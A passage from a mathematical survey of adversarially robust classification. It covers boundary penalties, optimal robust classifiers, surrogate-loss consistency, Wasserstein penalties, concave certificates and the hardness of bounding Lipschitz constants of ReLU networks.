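The equality is exact for every classifier, radius and data distribution, including the empirical distribution of a training sample. The penalty depends on the data and on $r$, and it is no easier to compute than the adversarial risk itself. The equality is still useful because it restates a question about an adversary as a question about geometry.

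The penalty depends on the score only through its decision boundary. Multiplying a score by 10 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 10 but leaves the boundary, and so the penalty, unchanged. The wave $0.01\sin(10{,}000x_1)$, which made the score $3x_1+4x_2$ about 20 times steeper, moves the boundary by at most 0.002.

The width of the strip depends on the norm that limits the adversary. For a flat boundary perpendicular to a unit vector $n$, the strip extends a Euclidean distance of $r\|n\|_*$ on each side, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. For images with 784 pixels and an adversary limited in the maximum norm, this distance is $r$ if the boundary depends on one pixel and $28r$ if it depends equally on all of them.

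### How the best threshold moves

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, works out the best robust classifier for several distributions on the line. In one of them, inputs lie between −1 and 1. The class +1 has density $(1-x)/3$ and makes up two thirds of the data, and the class −1 has density $(1+x)/6$. Suppose a classifier gives the label +1 to every input below a threshold $b$. Under attack, it gets the −1 examples below $b+r$ and the +1 examples above $b-r$ wrong, so its adversarial risk is

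$$\frac{(1+b+r)^2}{12}+\frac{(1-b+r)^2}{6}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $b=(1+r)/3$, where the adversarial risk is $\tfrac29(1+r)^2$. At the best threshold, the density of the −1 class at $b+r$ equals the density of the +1 class at $b-r$. When $r=0$, this is the usual rule of placing the boundary where the two classes are equally likely.

The classifier that labels every input +1 has no boundary and so no penalty, and its risk is 1/3 for every $r$. This is lower than the threshold's risk when $(1+r)^2>3/2$, that is, for $r$ above about 0.225.

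| r | Best threshold | Ordinary risk | Boundary penalty | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.2222 | 0 | 0.2222 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.2225 | 0.0464 | 0.2689 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.2233 | 0.0967 | 0.3200 |
| 0.3 | None (all +1) | 0.3333 | 0 | 0.3333 |

Up to the switch, robustness barely reduces accuracy, because moving the threshold slightly away from its best position raises the ordinary risk by only $r^2/36$. At the switch, the ordinary risk jumps by half.

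Other distributions behave differently. With two equally common classes that follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold stays midway between the means until $r$ reaches half the distance between them, so adversarial training does not reduce ordinary accuracy. If the two curves have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best interval to assign to the narrow class grows from ±1.36 at $r=0$ to ±2.35 at $r=0.5$. The boundary moves further than the adversary can move an input, and the ordinary error rises from 34 to 39 per cent.

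### Giving up a small region

The penalty can also remove a region entirely. In another of Frank's examples, class −1 occupies the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 with density 1/5 and makes up 10 per cent of the data. Class +1 fills the rest of the interval from −1 to 1 with density 3/5.

The classifier that labels exactly the middle interval −1 makes no ordinary errors, but the strips within $r$ of its two boundary points contain a mass of $1.6r$, which is its adversarial risk. Shrinking the middle region by $r$ at each end lowers this risk to $0.8r$. The smaller region misclassifies −1 examples with a mass of $0.4r$, and another $0.4r$ lies within reach of the new boundary, but the adversary can no longer affect any +1 example. At $r=1/8$ the risk equals 0.1, the mass of the whole −1 class, and for larger $r$ no classifier beats the one that labels everything +1.

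For $r$ between 1/8 and 1/4, however, keeping the shrunken region gives the same adversarial risk as removing it. Keeping it gains nothing under attack, because the adversary can push every −1 example out of it, but it also loses nothing, because no +1 example can reach it. At $r=1/8$, both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 0.1, but the ordinary error is 5 per cent with the region and 10 per cent without it. (Frank's formula for this difference gives a value four times too large.) Choosing well among equally robust classifiers can therefore recover some accuracy.

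Frank proves that such simplification is typical in one dimension. If both classes have densities, some optimal robust classifier consists only of regions longer than $2r$. If the data also fill an interval and both classes occur throughout it, the number of regions never increases with $r$. In higher dimensions with the Euclidean distance, Bungert and colleagues prove that some optimal classifier has a boundary without corners, even if the data are a finite sample.

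### Whether an optimal robust classifier exists

There may be no classifier that attains the lowest possible risk, since a sequence of increasingly complicated classifiers could approach it without reaching it. The Bayes classifier minimises the ordinary risk by giving each input its more likely label. The adversarial risk cannot be minimised one input at a time in this way, because the loss at an input depends on the labels the classifier gives to all inputs within distance $r$.

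Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that an optimal classifier exists for attacks in any norm if at least one of the classes has a density. They take a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the minimum, and enlarge the set of points each classifier assigns to one class by $r$ in every direction. Every point in an enlarged set belongs to a ball of radius $r$ inside that set, which limits how irregular the boundary can be. Some subsequence of the enlarged sets therefore converges almost everywhere, and the corresponding limit of the original sets attains the minimum. The extended version corrects two errors in the conference paper's theorems, one in the definition of the ball property and the other about whether the enlarged sets are measurable in arbitrary metric spaces.

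Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists in a complementary setting, where the adversary moves inputs by strictly less than $r$. Their proof covers training samples and more general spaces. They also show that an optimal classifier for two classes gains nothing from "soft" outputs between 0 and 1. Extending the perimeter to soft classifiers gives a quantity called the total variation, and the resulting problem is convex with the same minimum. Thresholding an optimal soft classifier gives an optimal set.

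*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a three-class example in which every robust classifier must choose among the three labels with equal probability at one point. In the same example, the optimal risk is 1/3 for every distribution in a sequence but 2/3 for the limit, so it can jump when the data change slightly. Such a jump can also occur with two classes. If one class sits at −1 and the other at 1, an adversary who can move inputs by up to 1 can bring both to 0 and force a risk of 1/2, but if the points are slightly further apart, the risk falls to 0.

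### Small perturbations

As $r$ shrinks, the strip narrows to the boundary. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that $\mathrm{Per}_r$ converges to a local perimeter, in a sense that also lets one compare minimisers. If the densities are continuous, the weight at each boundary point is the sum of the two densities there. In the threshold example, this sum is 4/9 at $x=1/3$, so the estimated penalty at $r=0.1$ is $0.1 \times 4/9 \approx 0.044$, compared with a true value of 0.046.

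The limit matters most when several classifiers share the lowest ordinary risk. Under a regularity condition, Bungert and Stinson show that the robust classifiers approach one with the shortest weighted boundary among these. When the densities are continuous, adversarial training therefore favours classifiers whose boundaries lie where data are sparse.

The regularity condition matters when densities jump, and an example in the same paper appears to violate it. The −1 class has density 3/16 from −2 to −1 and 2/16 from −1 to 1, and the +1 class has density 2/16 from −1 to 1 and 5/16 from 1 to 2. Every threshold from −1 to 1 is equally accurate. Bungert and Stinson conclude that small perturbations select the threshold −1, whose limiting weight is 3/16 instead of 4/16. But the threshold 0 has an adversarial risk of $(1+r)/4$, and no classifier can do better for $r$ up to 1/2, because if the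 adversary shifts all −1 examples right by $r$ and all +1 examples left by $r$, the classes overlap by exactly $(1+r)/4$. The threshold 0 thus stays optimal as $r$ shrinks. Only boundaries at least $r$ to the left of −1 get the lower weight, and moving the boundary there adds more ordinary error than it removes from the penalty.

These results measure closeness by the volume on which two classifiers disagree, so they don't exclude thin spikes or tiny islands far from the Bayes boundary. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, rule these out by showing that, on any bounded region, every point of the robust set lies close to the Bayes set and vice versa, provided that the difference between the two densities changes at a nonzero rate where it crosses zero. They prove that the distance shrinks at least as fast as $r^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions,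 and expect the true rate to be $r$. The proven rate is practically useless for 784 pixels, since $r^{1/786}$ is above 0.99 even at $r=0.001$.

### Why a convex loss can miss the optimum

Training cannot minimise the number of errors directly, so it minimises a surrogate loss $\phi$ of the margin, such as the hinge loss. A surrogate is consistent if any sequence of predictors whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has an error rate that approaches its minimum. The hinge and logistic losses are consistent in ordinary classification. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution.

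The adversarial hinge risk can approach its minimum even when the adversarial error rate does not. Suppose both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed on $[-1,1]$, and let $r=2$. The lowest possible adversarial error rate is 1/2, achieved by labelling everything −1. With the score $v(x)=x/n$, the adversary can push every +1 example to a negative score and every −1 example to a positive one, so the adversarial error rate is 1 for every $n$. The adversarial hinge risk is $1+2/n$, which tends to its minimum of 1 and is within 2 per cent of it at $n=100$.

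This failure can occur without a steep predictor. The Lipschitz constant of $x/n$ is $1/n$, so a Lipschitz penalty would not discourage it. The score is so close to 0 that a tiny change in its value flips the label.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. For continuous, non-increasing losses that tend to 0 at large margins, a surrogate is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if

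$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, and the condition requires some nonzero score to have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. Every convex loss violates it, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is at least $\phi(0)$. The capped loss $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha,0))$ meets it, since the average at $\alpha=1$ is 1/2 and $\phi(0)=1$. For this loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also bound the excess error by a multiple of the excess surrogate risk. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$ meets the condition for $\tau>0$ but not for $\tau=0$.

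Convex losses still succeed for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is consistent under attack exactly when the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal. For two equally weighted Gaussians with the same variance, such a loss is consistent under attack if $r$ is less than half the distance between the means. In the threshold example, it fails only at the switch, $r\approx0.225$.

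Uniqueness can also fail at every radius. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the label is +1 with probability 1/4 below 0 and 3/4 above. The Bayes threshold is 0, but for $r$ up to 1/3 every threshold between $-r$ and $r$ has the same adversarial risk, $(1+3r)/4$. It is not known in general which distributions have a unique robust classifier. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies how quickly the error rate falls as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum.

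### Using the equality in practice

The equality describes the best classifier among all sets but does not give a way to find one. Bungert and colleagues acknowledge that several points remain open before it can lead to an algorithm. Measuring the penalty for a neural network requires deciding which examples lie within $r$ of its boundary, the same problem that attacks and certificates address.

One can train with the total variation as an explicit penalty instead of searching for attacks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two approaches on a two-dimensional problem with a strip in which the Bayes classifier is not unique. In that strip, ordinary training follows the individual data points and produces a highly oscillating boundary. Both the penalty and adversarial training give a short boundary with stretches parallel to the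 axes, which a maximum-norm perimeter favours. This result supports the geometric picture in two dimensions but does not show that it holds for images. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) develops the theory of this penalty further.

The results on surrogates suggest replacing the logistic loss with a capped one. But the capped loss is constant for negative margins, so its gradient is zero on misclassified examples and gradient descent cannot learn from them.

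A more basic difficulty is that training uses only a sample. If training inputs with different labels are all more than $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around them do not overlap, so any classifier that gives each ball the label of its centre has zero adversarial risk on the sample, whatever it does elsewhere. Since MNIST images are typically about 10 apart, the penalty at $r=1$ leaves the classifier undetermined on most of the input space. The shape of the boundary between the balls, and hence the error on new images, depends on the network and the training procedure.

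## When the Lipschitz penalty is exact, and tighter alternatives

The Lipschitz penalty is easier to bound than the boundary penalty, but the theorem of Cranko and colleagues guarantees exactness only for convex or nearly convex losses. A weaker condition, which concerns only how the loss behaves far from the data, is enough for the penalty to be exact.

### A steepest slope that extends to infinity

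Suppose that inputs can be any vectors, that the transport ball has order 1 and that the loss $f$ has a finite Lipschitz constant. The penalty $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$ is exact at every radius if, for some point $x_0$,

$$\limsup_{\|x'-x_0\|\to\infty}\frac{f(x')-f(x_0)}{\|x'-x_0\|}=\mathrm{lip}(f).$$

The left side is the growth rate of the loss, the steepest rise per unit of distance that persists over arbitrarily long moves. It does not depend on $x_0$, because changing the starting point changes the rise and the distance only by bounded amounts. Chu traces the growth rate to Gao and Kleywegt. Chu and colleagues list the condition as "tightness at infinity", credit it to a 2022 paper by Gao and others, and prove theorems that extend it to orders above 1 and to costs that are not distances.

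To prove exactness, choose a far point $x'$ at distance $D$ from $x_0$ where the ratio is close to $\mathrm{lip}(f)$. Let $a$ be the average distance of the data from $x_0$, which we assume to be finite. The opponent takes the same share $m=r/(D+a)$ of the mass at every data point and sends it to $x'$. This costs at most $m(D+a)=r$. The average loss of the data is at most $f(x_0)+a\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$, so the expected loss rises by at least

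$$r\cdot\frac{f(x')-f(x_0)-a\,\mathrm{lip}(f)}{D+a}.$$

As $D$ grows, $a$ becomes negligible and this tends to $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$, which is also the upper bound. The argument does not use convexity. It explains why the W-shaped loss has no slackness even when all the data lie under its central hump.

The penalty is exact at every radius only if this condition holds. If the growth rate is below $\mathrm{lip}(f)$, let $g$ be a number between the two. Moving the data an average distance of $r$ then raises the expected loss by at most $gr+b$ for some constant $b$, which is less than $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$ for large $r$. The penalty can still be exact at small radii, for example for the capped loss $\min(|x|,1)$ with all the data at 0 and $r\le1$. Because the robust risk is a concave function of the radius, a penalty that is exact at one radius is exact at all smaller ones.

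*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* gives a second condition, meant for bounded inputs. The loss must reach its steepest average rise at some distance from a point $z_0$, and the data must come arbitrarily close to $z_0$. Its lemma states that the penalty is then exact at every radius, but this cannot be right. The capped loss with all the data at 0 meets the condition, but at $r=2$ the penalty is 2 and the loss can rise by only 1.

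### Common cases

The table compares four losses on data that all lie at 0, with the label +1 for the hinge losses and 0 for the absolute errors.

| Loss | Growth rate | Lipschitz constant | Radii where the penalty is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss of the score $3x_1+4x_2$, Euclidean norm | 5 | 5 | All |
| Absolute error of a small ReLU network (below) | 1 | 10 | Up to 0.1 |
| Absolute error of the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ | 0 | 0.25 | None |
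| Hinge loss of a linear score on 784 pixels between 0 and 1, with half the weights +1 and half −1, maximum norm | None, since no input is further than 1 away | 784 | None |

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves the equality for linear scores without assuming a convex loss, as long as the loss eventually climbs at its steepest rate. The printed condition appears to require the slope to approach the same value in both directions, which even the hinge loss fails to do, but one direction is enough. The paper also treats regression where the opponent can change labels, and changing a label by one unit counts as a distance of 1. The penalty is then $r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)\max(\|w\|_*,1)$, where $L$ is the loss as a function of the error. It is the same for all weights with a dual norm below 1, because the opponent does better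 by changing the labels.

The ReLU network in the table computes $v(x)=x+9\,\tau(x)$, where $\tau$ is a tent function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.1 at $x=0.1$ and returns to 0 at $x=0.2$. Five neurons are enough to build $v$. The network has slope 10 where the tent rises and slope 1 outside the tent. At $r=1$ the penalty is 10, while the true rise in the expected loss is 1.9.

In general, the biases in a ReLU network become negligible at large distances, so the growth rate of $|v|$ is the network's largest absolute output on inputs of length 1 with all biases set to zero. The penalty for the absolute error is exact at every radius only if this growth rate equals the network's Lipschitz constant, which ordinary training does not ensure.

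With the hinge loss, whether the penalty is exact also depends on the labels. For the single neuron $\max(x,0)$, the loss on an example labelled +1 never exceeds 1. The loss on an example labelled −1 is $1+\max(x,0)$, which grows at rate 1 for all $x>0$, so one such example in the sample is enough to make the penalty exact.

The sigmoid is steepest at a single point, and its output is bounded. With the data at 0, the penalty at $r=1$ is 0.25, close to the true rise of 0.231, but at $r=10$ the penalty is 2.5 and the rise is 0.5.

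The pixel example shows that a box constraint can make the penalty too large even at tiny radii. The opponent wants to brighten the pixels with weight −1 and darken those with weight +1, but the pixels of a black image cannot be darkened, so the loss rises by 392 per unit of distance instead of 784.

### Gradient penalties for orders above 1

At orders $p$ above 1, the worst-case risk is rarely the ordinary risk plus a penalty, but for small radii $r$ it comes close. Bai and colleagues' attack for small budgets raises the expected loss by about $rS$, where $S=(\mathbb{E}_\mu[s^q])^{1/q}$ averages the slopes $s(x)$ of the loss at the data and $1/p+1/q=1$. Gao and colleagues prove that, as $r$ tends to 0, the worst case over the ball of order $p$ exceeds the ordinary risk by $rS$, up to an error that is small compared with $r$. The penalty $rS$ uses the average slope at order ∞ and the root-mean-square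 slope at order 2. It depends only on slopes at the data, so steep slopes elsewhere do not affect it.

The theorem requires a differentiable loss whose gradients at $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $h(x)\|x'-x\|^\kappa$ for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The order must be at least $1+\kappa$, and $h$ must not be too large on average.

The proof is short at order 2 if the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. Moving $x$ a distance $d(x)$ then raises its loss by at most $s(x)d(x)+\tfrac12Hd(x)^2$. The average of $d^2$ is at most $r^2$, so the average of $s\,d$ is at most $rS$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where $S$ is the root-mean-square slope. The expected loss therefore rises by at most $rS+\tfrac12Hr^2$. Conversely, moving each input a distance $r\,s(x)/S$ in its steepest direction raises the expected loss by at least $rS-\tfrac12Hr^2$.

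If $H$ is known, adding $\tfrac12Hr^2$ to the penalty gives a guarantee. Without that term, the penalty is only an estimate and can be too low or too high. In the earlier hinge example, with a margin of 2, $w=(3,4)$ and $r=0.1$, the slope at the data is 0, so the gradient penalty is 0, but the worst case at order 2 is 0.0625. Rounding off the corner of the hinge loss would hardly change either number. For a loss that follows the steep wave, $0.01+0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$, with data spread evenly along the line, the root-mean-square slope is about 71. At $r=0.05$ the penalty is about 3.5, although the loss can never rise by more than 0.02. Here $H$ is a million, so the estimate is reliable only for radii far below 0.0001. ReLU networks have kinks, so they have no finite $H$.

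At order 1, the corresponding penalty is the steepest slope at any data point. Gao and colleagues show that it tends to $\mathrm{lip}(f)$ as the sample grows, if the data have a continuous density that is positive wherever the loss is steep. In high dimensions, this convergence can take an unrealistic number of examples, as with the random slope checks on kernel machines.

They point out that deep-learning researchers had already used gradient penalties as a heuristic for adversarial training and for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. The theorem gives the quantity that such a penalty approximates.

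### Regression with Lipschitz-constrained networks

Nonparametric regression estimates an unknown function without assuming a formula for it, which is what universal approximators are usually used for. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* minimises the worst-case risk over ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ in the maximum norm, and lets $K$ grow with the sample size $n$.

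The exact penalty form fails in this setting. Because the paper caps the networks' outputs, the absolute error far from the data can grow only through the label, at rate 1. The absolute error has Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{lip}(v)+1$, so the growth condition holds only for constant predictors. The paper instead proves a lower bound at order 1. Suppose a share $m$ of the data lies where the loss has its steepest slope on the data, $S_{\max}$, and the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. The opponent can raise the expected loss by at least $rS_{\max}-Hr^2/m$ by moving only this share a distance $r/m$. With $m=0.1$, the subtracted term is $10Hr^2$.

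The main theorem concerns the excess worst-case risk, the gap between the estimator's worst-case risk and the lowest one possible. For Lipschitz losses and a target with smoothness $\alpha\ge1$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives) in $d$ dimensions, it is at most of the order of

$$\text{complexity of the networks}+K^{-\alpha/(d+1)}+rK.$$

A larger $K$ lets the networks approximate the target better, but also makes the class more complex and the adversary more effective. With the best choice of $K$ and a small enough radius, the excess risk shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the rates for $d=10$ and $\alpha=1$, alongside earlier results that the paper cites for ordinary risk.

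| Risk and class of networks | Rate | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk, no Lipschitz limit | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Ordinary risk, Lipschitz limit | $n^{-1/13}$ | 8,192 times |
| Worst-case risk, Lipschitz limit, squared error | $n^{-2/25}$ | about 5,800 times |
| Worst-case risk, Lipschitz limit, Lipschitz loss | $n^{-1/23}$ | about 8.4 million times |

These are upper bounds on the error. No matching lower bound exists for the worst-case risk, so part of the slowness may come from the proofs. A more serious restriction is that the worst-case rates in the table require the radius $r$ to shrink at least as fast as about $n^{-0.52}$. If $r$ stays fixed, the term $rK$ grows with the sample size and the bound becomes useless, so the theorem does not cover an attacker whose strength is independent of the sample size.

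The paper also uses the result to bound excess risk under distribution shift. For any distribution in the ball, the excess ordinary risk is at most the excess worst-case risk plus $4r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the error.

In simulations with 1,000 training examples and ten inputs, the robust method beat ordinary training. It seems to have mainly prevented overfitting, because its advantage was largest when the training data were clean. In that case, its classification accuracy on ordinary test data was 86.8 per cent, against 77.2 for ordinary training. When a quarter of the training examples came from a shifted distribution with reversed labels, the scores were 83.0 and 81.3. On 3,000 MNIST images with random occlusions, bright corners or noise, some of them relabelled, the gains were at most about 1.2 percentage points, and neither these tests nor the simulations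 involved an adversary.

### Concave certificates

The examples so far suggest replacing the straight line $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$ by a curve that can flatten out. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu builds this curve from the growth function of each data point,

$$G_x(t)=\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le t}f(x')-f(x),$$

the largest rise in loss from moving $x$ a distance of at most $t$. Let $G_{\max}(t)$ be the largest of these values over the training sample, and let $C$ be its least concave majorant, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $G_{\max}$. At order 1,

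$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sup_{t\ge r}\frac rt\,G_x(t)\Big]\;\le\;\sup_{\nu:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\;\le\;C(r).$$

The expression inside the average on the left is the least star-shaped majorant of $G_x$. This is the smallest function above $G_x$ whose ratio to the distance never increases. The ratio also never increases for concave functions that start at or above 0, so the left side never exceeds the right.

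For the lower bound, the opponent chooses a distance $t\ge r$ for each data point and moves a share $r/t$ of its mass to the worst input within that distance. The average distance moved is then at most $r$ for each data point. For the upper bound, mass that moves a distance $t$ gains at most $G_{\max}(t)\le C(t)$. Because $C$ is concave and the average distance is at most $r$, the total gain is at most $C(r)$. At order $p$, the same argument applies to $G(u^{1/p})$ as a function of $u$, evaluated at $u=r^p$.

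The proof does not require a convex, differentiable or Lipschitz loss. If $f$ has a finite Lipschitz constant, then $G_{\max}(t)\le\mathrm{lip}(f)\,t$. This bound is concave in $t$, so $C(r)$ never exceeds the Lipschitz penalty. In the next table, all the data lie at a single point, where the upper bound is exact because the opponent can choose any mixture of distances with an average of at most $r$.

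| Loss and data | Growth function | Upper bound $C(r)$ | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(\lvert x\rvert,1)$, data at 0 | $\min(t,1)$ | $\min(r,1)$ | $r$ |
| 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there, data at 0 | The same step | $\min(2r,1)$ | Infinite |
| $\sqrt{\lvert x\rvert}$, data at 0 | $\sqrt t$ | $\sqrt r$ | Infinite |
| Hinge loss with $w=(3,4)$, data at margin 2 | $\max(5t-1,0)$ | $5r$ | $5r$ |
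| Absolute error of the network with the tent, data at 0 | $10t$ up to 0.1, then $\max(1,t)$ | $10r$ up to 0.1, then $0.9+r$ | $10r$ |

For the capped loss in the first row, the lower bound is also $\min(r,1)$, so the two bounds determine the worst case. They differ in the last row. At $r=1$ the lower bound is 1, because its adversary moves mass a single distance and leaves the rest in place. The best plan raises the loss by 1.9 by moving nearly all the mass to the top of the tent and a tiny share very far away.

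With several data points, the upper bound can be loose because $G_{\max}$ assigns every point the growth of the most vulnerable one. In the earlier capped-loss example, half the data are at 0 and half at 3. At $r=0.25$ the true rise is 0.25, which equals the upper bound, and the lower bound is 0.125. At $r=1$ the true rise is 0.5, which equals the lower bound, and the upper bound is 1. Transport duality gives the exact value with each point's own growth function, and gives $C(r)$ with $G_{\max}$ for every point.

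Chu also proves that, at any finite order, the two bounds are either both finite at every radius or both infinite at every radius. For a linear predictor with nonzero weights and the loss $|\text{error}|^a$, they are finite exactly when the order is at least $a$, so the squared error needs order at least 2, as observed earlier.

### Growth functions of deep networks

Computing $G_x(t)$ for a network requires finding the strongest attack of size $t$ on the input $x$. Attack algorithms may miss it and so underestimate the growth, but the certificate needs an upper bound at every distance and for every data point. Chu therefore uses a relaxation called the adversarial score, which is any non-decreasing concave function $F$ such that moving any input by at most $t$ changes the output by at most $F(t)$. If one layer has score $F_1$ and the next has score $F_2$, the two together have score $F_2(F_1(t))$,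 so a score for the whole network can be built layer by layer.

This helps when layers saturate. For a layer of sigmoids $\sigma$ in the maximum norm, the score is $\sigma(t/2)-\sigma(-t/2)$, which never exceeds 1, while the Lipschitz bound is $t/4$. At $t=1$ the score is 0.245 and the bound is 0.25, and at $t=8$ they are 0.96 and 2. Softmax, tanh and normalisation layers also have scores below their Lipschitz bounds, and so do attention maps if their inputs are bounded.

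For linear layers, ReLU activations and the cross-entropy loss, however, the score equals the Lipschitz bound. The adversarial score of an ordinary ReLU network is therefore $r$ times the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, the same kind of bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. Because the score covers perturbations of every possible input, it cannot account for the fact that a trained network may be flat near its data.

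Chu tested the score on a regression problem built from the Madrid road network, predicting the shortest travel time to the city centre from the coordinates of 1,000 randomly chosen junctions. The predictor was a tanh network with two layers of 16 neurons, trained with the absolute error, and the budget went up to $r=0.001$. Changing a label by one unit used 0.0001 of the budget, so the full budget also allowed a label change of 10 units. All three estimates (the Lipschitz penalty, the gradient penalty and the adversarial score) rose during training as the training loss fell. The score stayed well below the Lipschitz penalty and fluctuated less than the gradient penalty. Chu plots these curves without tabulating them, and compares the estimates with each other instead of with the loss under an actual attack, so it remains unknown how close the score comes to the true worst case.

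The growth functions also give a bound on overfitting. If the true distribution lies within $r$ of the sample, the risk of any predictor in a class exceeds its empirical risk by at most the largest $C(r)$ in the class. Unlike many classical bounds, this one has no explicit factor for width or depth. For a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion examples, Chu compares a standard term from the classical bounds, about 365, with the radius $n^{-1/d}$, about 0.998 for $d=12{,}288$. But both figures omit constants and the norms of the weights, which can be very large in a deep network. A radius of 0.998 also means that a billion examples reduce the distance to the true distribution by only 0.2 per cent compared with a single example.

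In a second experiment, Chu tested the predicted independence from network size by training convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images against one-step attacks in the sum, Euclidean and maximum norms. Chu measured the gap between training and test accuracy, with ten runs per setting. The baseline had four layers, a width of 1,024 and 784 inputs. Changing the width, or using two or six layers, did not make the gap increase sharply, and images with 196 pixels gave a larger gap than images with 3,136. These results agree with the theory but test it only weakly, because the sizes varied by small factors and Chu measured accuracy instead of the certificate.

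## Lipschitz limits in neural networks: expressiveness, accuracy and size

For a ReLU network, both the Lipschitz penalty and Chu's adversarial score depend on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. If this product is much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, it gives weak robustness certificates, and penalising it may rule out good classifiers as well as steep ones.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

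The network $v(x)=\sum_j\max(w_j\cdot x,0)$ has one hidden layer. At any input, its gradient is the sum of the weight vectors $w_j$ of the neurons that are switched on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every on/off combination occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the length of the longest sum of a subset of the $w_j$. With 100 neurons there are about $10^{30}$ subsets.

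Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use this structure to prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers of weights. The squared length of a subset sum is a convex quadratic function of the on/off variables, and maximising such a function over a cube is known to be NP-hard.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove this for the sum and maximum norms, even when the estimate may be off by a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a later result that no constant factor is achievable for three-layer networks unless P = NP. One way to see this is that a final ReLU turns any output that is never positive into the constant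 0, which has Lipschitz constant 0. An estimate that is correct up to a factor would therefore reveal whether the output is ever positive, which is already NP-hard to decide.

The problem is easier when the input dimension $d$ is small, because $m$ neurons have only about $m^d$ on/off combinations. The 2025 paper proves that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows in proportion to $d$. These results all concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse.

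### How far the product of layer norms overestimates

The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and the product of these norms is the kind of upper bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. It can be too large even for two neurons that compute the absolute value:

$$|x|=\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0).$$

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Each layer's weight vector has Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product would be correct only if both neurons could be active at once and change the output in the same direction.

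In general, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if each activation layer maps the direction that the previous layer stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that if these directions are random and the layers are wide, each activation layer preserves at most a fraction $1/\pi$ of the stretch. With five layers of weights, the product could then be about 100 times too large. Their refinement, SeqLip, bounds the layers in pairs. They test it on small networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search finds nearly the true constant.

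| Layers | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true Lipschitz constant hardly changes up to seven layers, while the product of the layers' norms grows by a factor of nine. For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the product is 4.5 million, SeqLip gives 820,000, and a numerical search found no slope steeper than 108. The true constant may be higher than 108, because the same kind of search missed the steepest slopes of the small networks. If the top score leads by 10, the certified radius is about 0.07 with a constant of 108 and about 0.0000016 with a constant of 4.5 million.

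Errors in the constants of single layers multiply in the same way. Scaman and Virmaux take the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant to be 1. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects this to 1/4. For a network with nine sigmoid layers, the correction lowers the product by a factor of $4^9=262{,}144$.

### A tighter bound by convex optimisation

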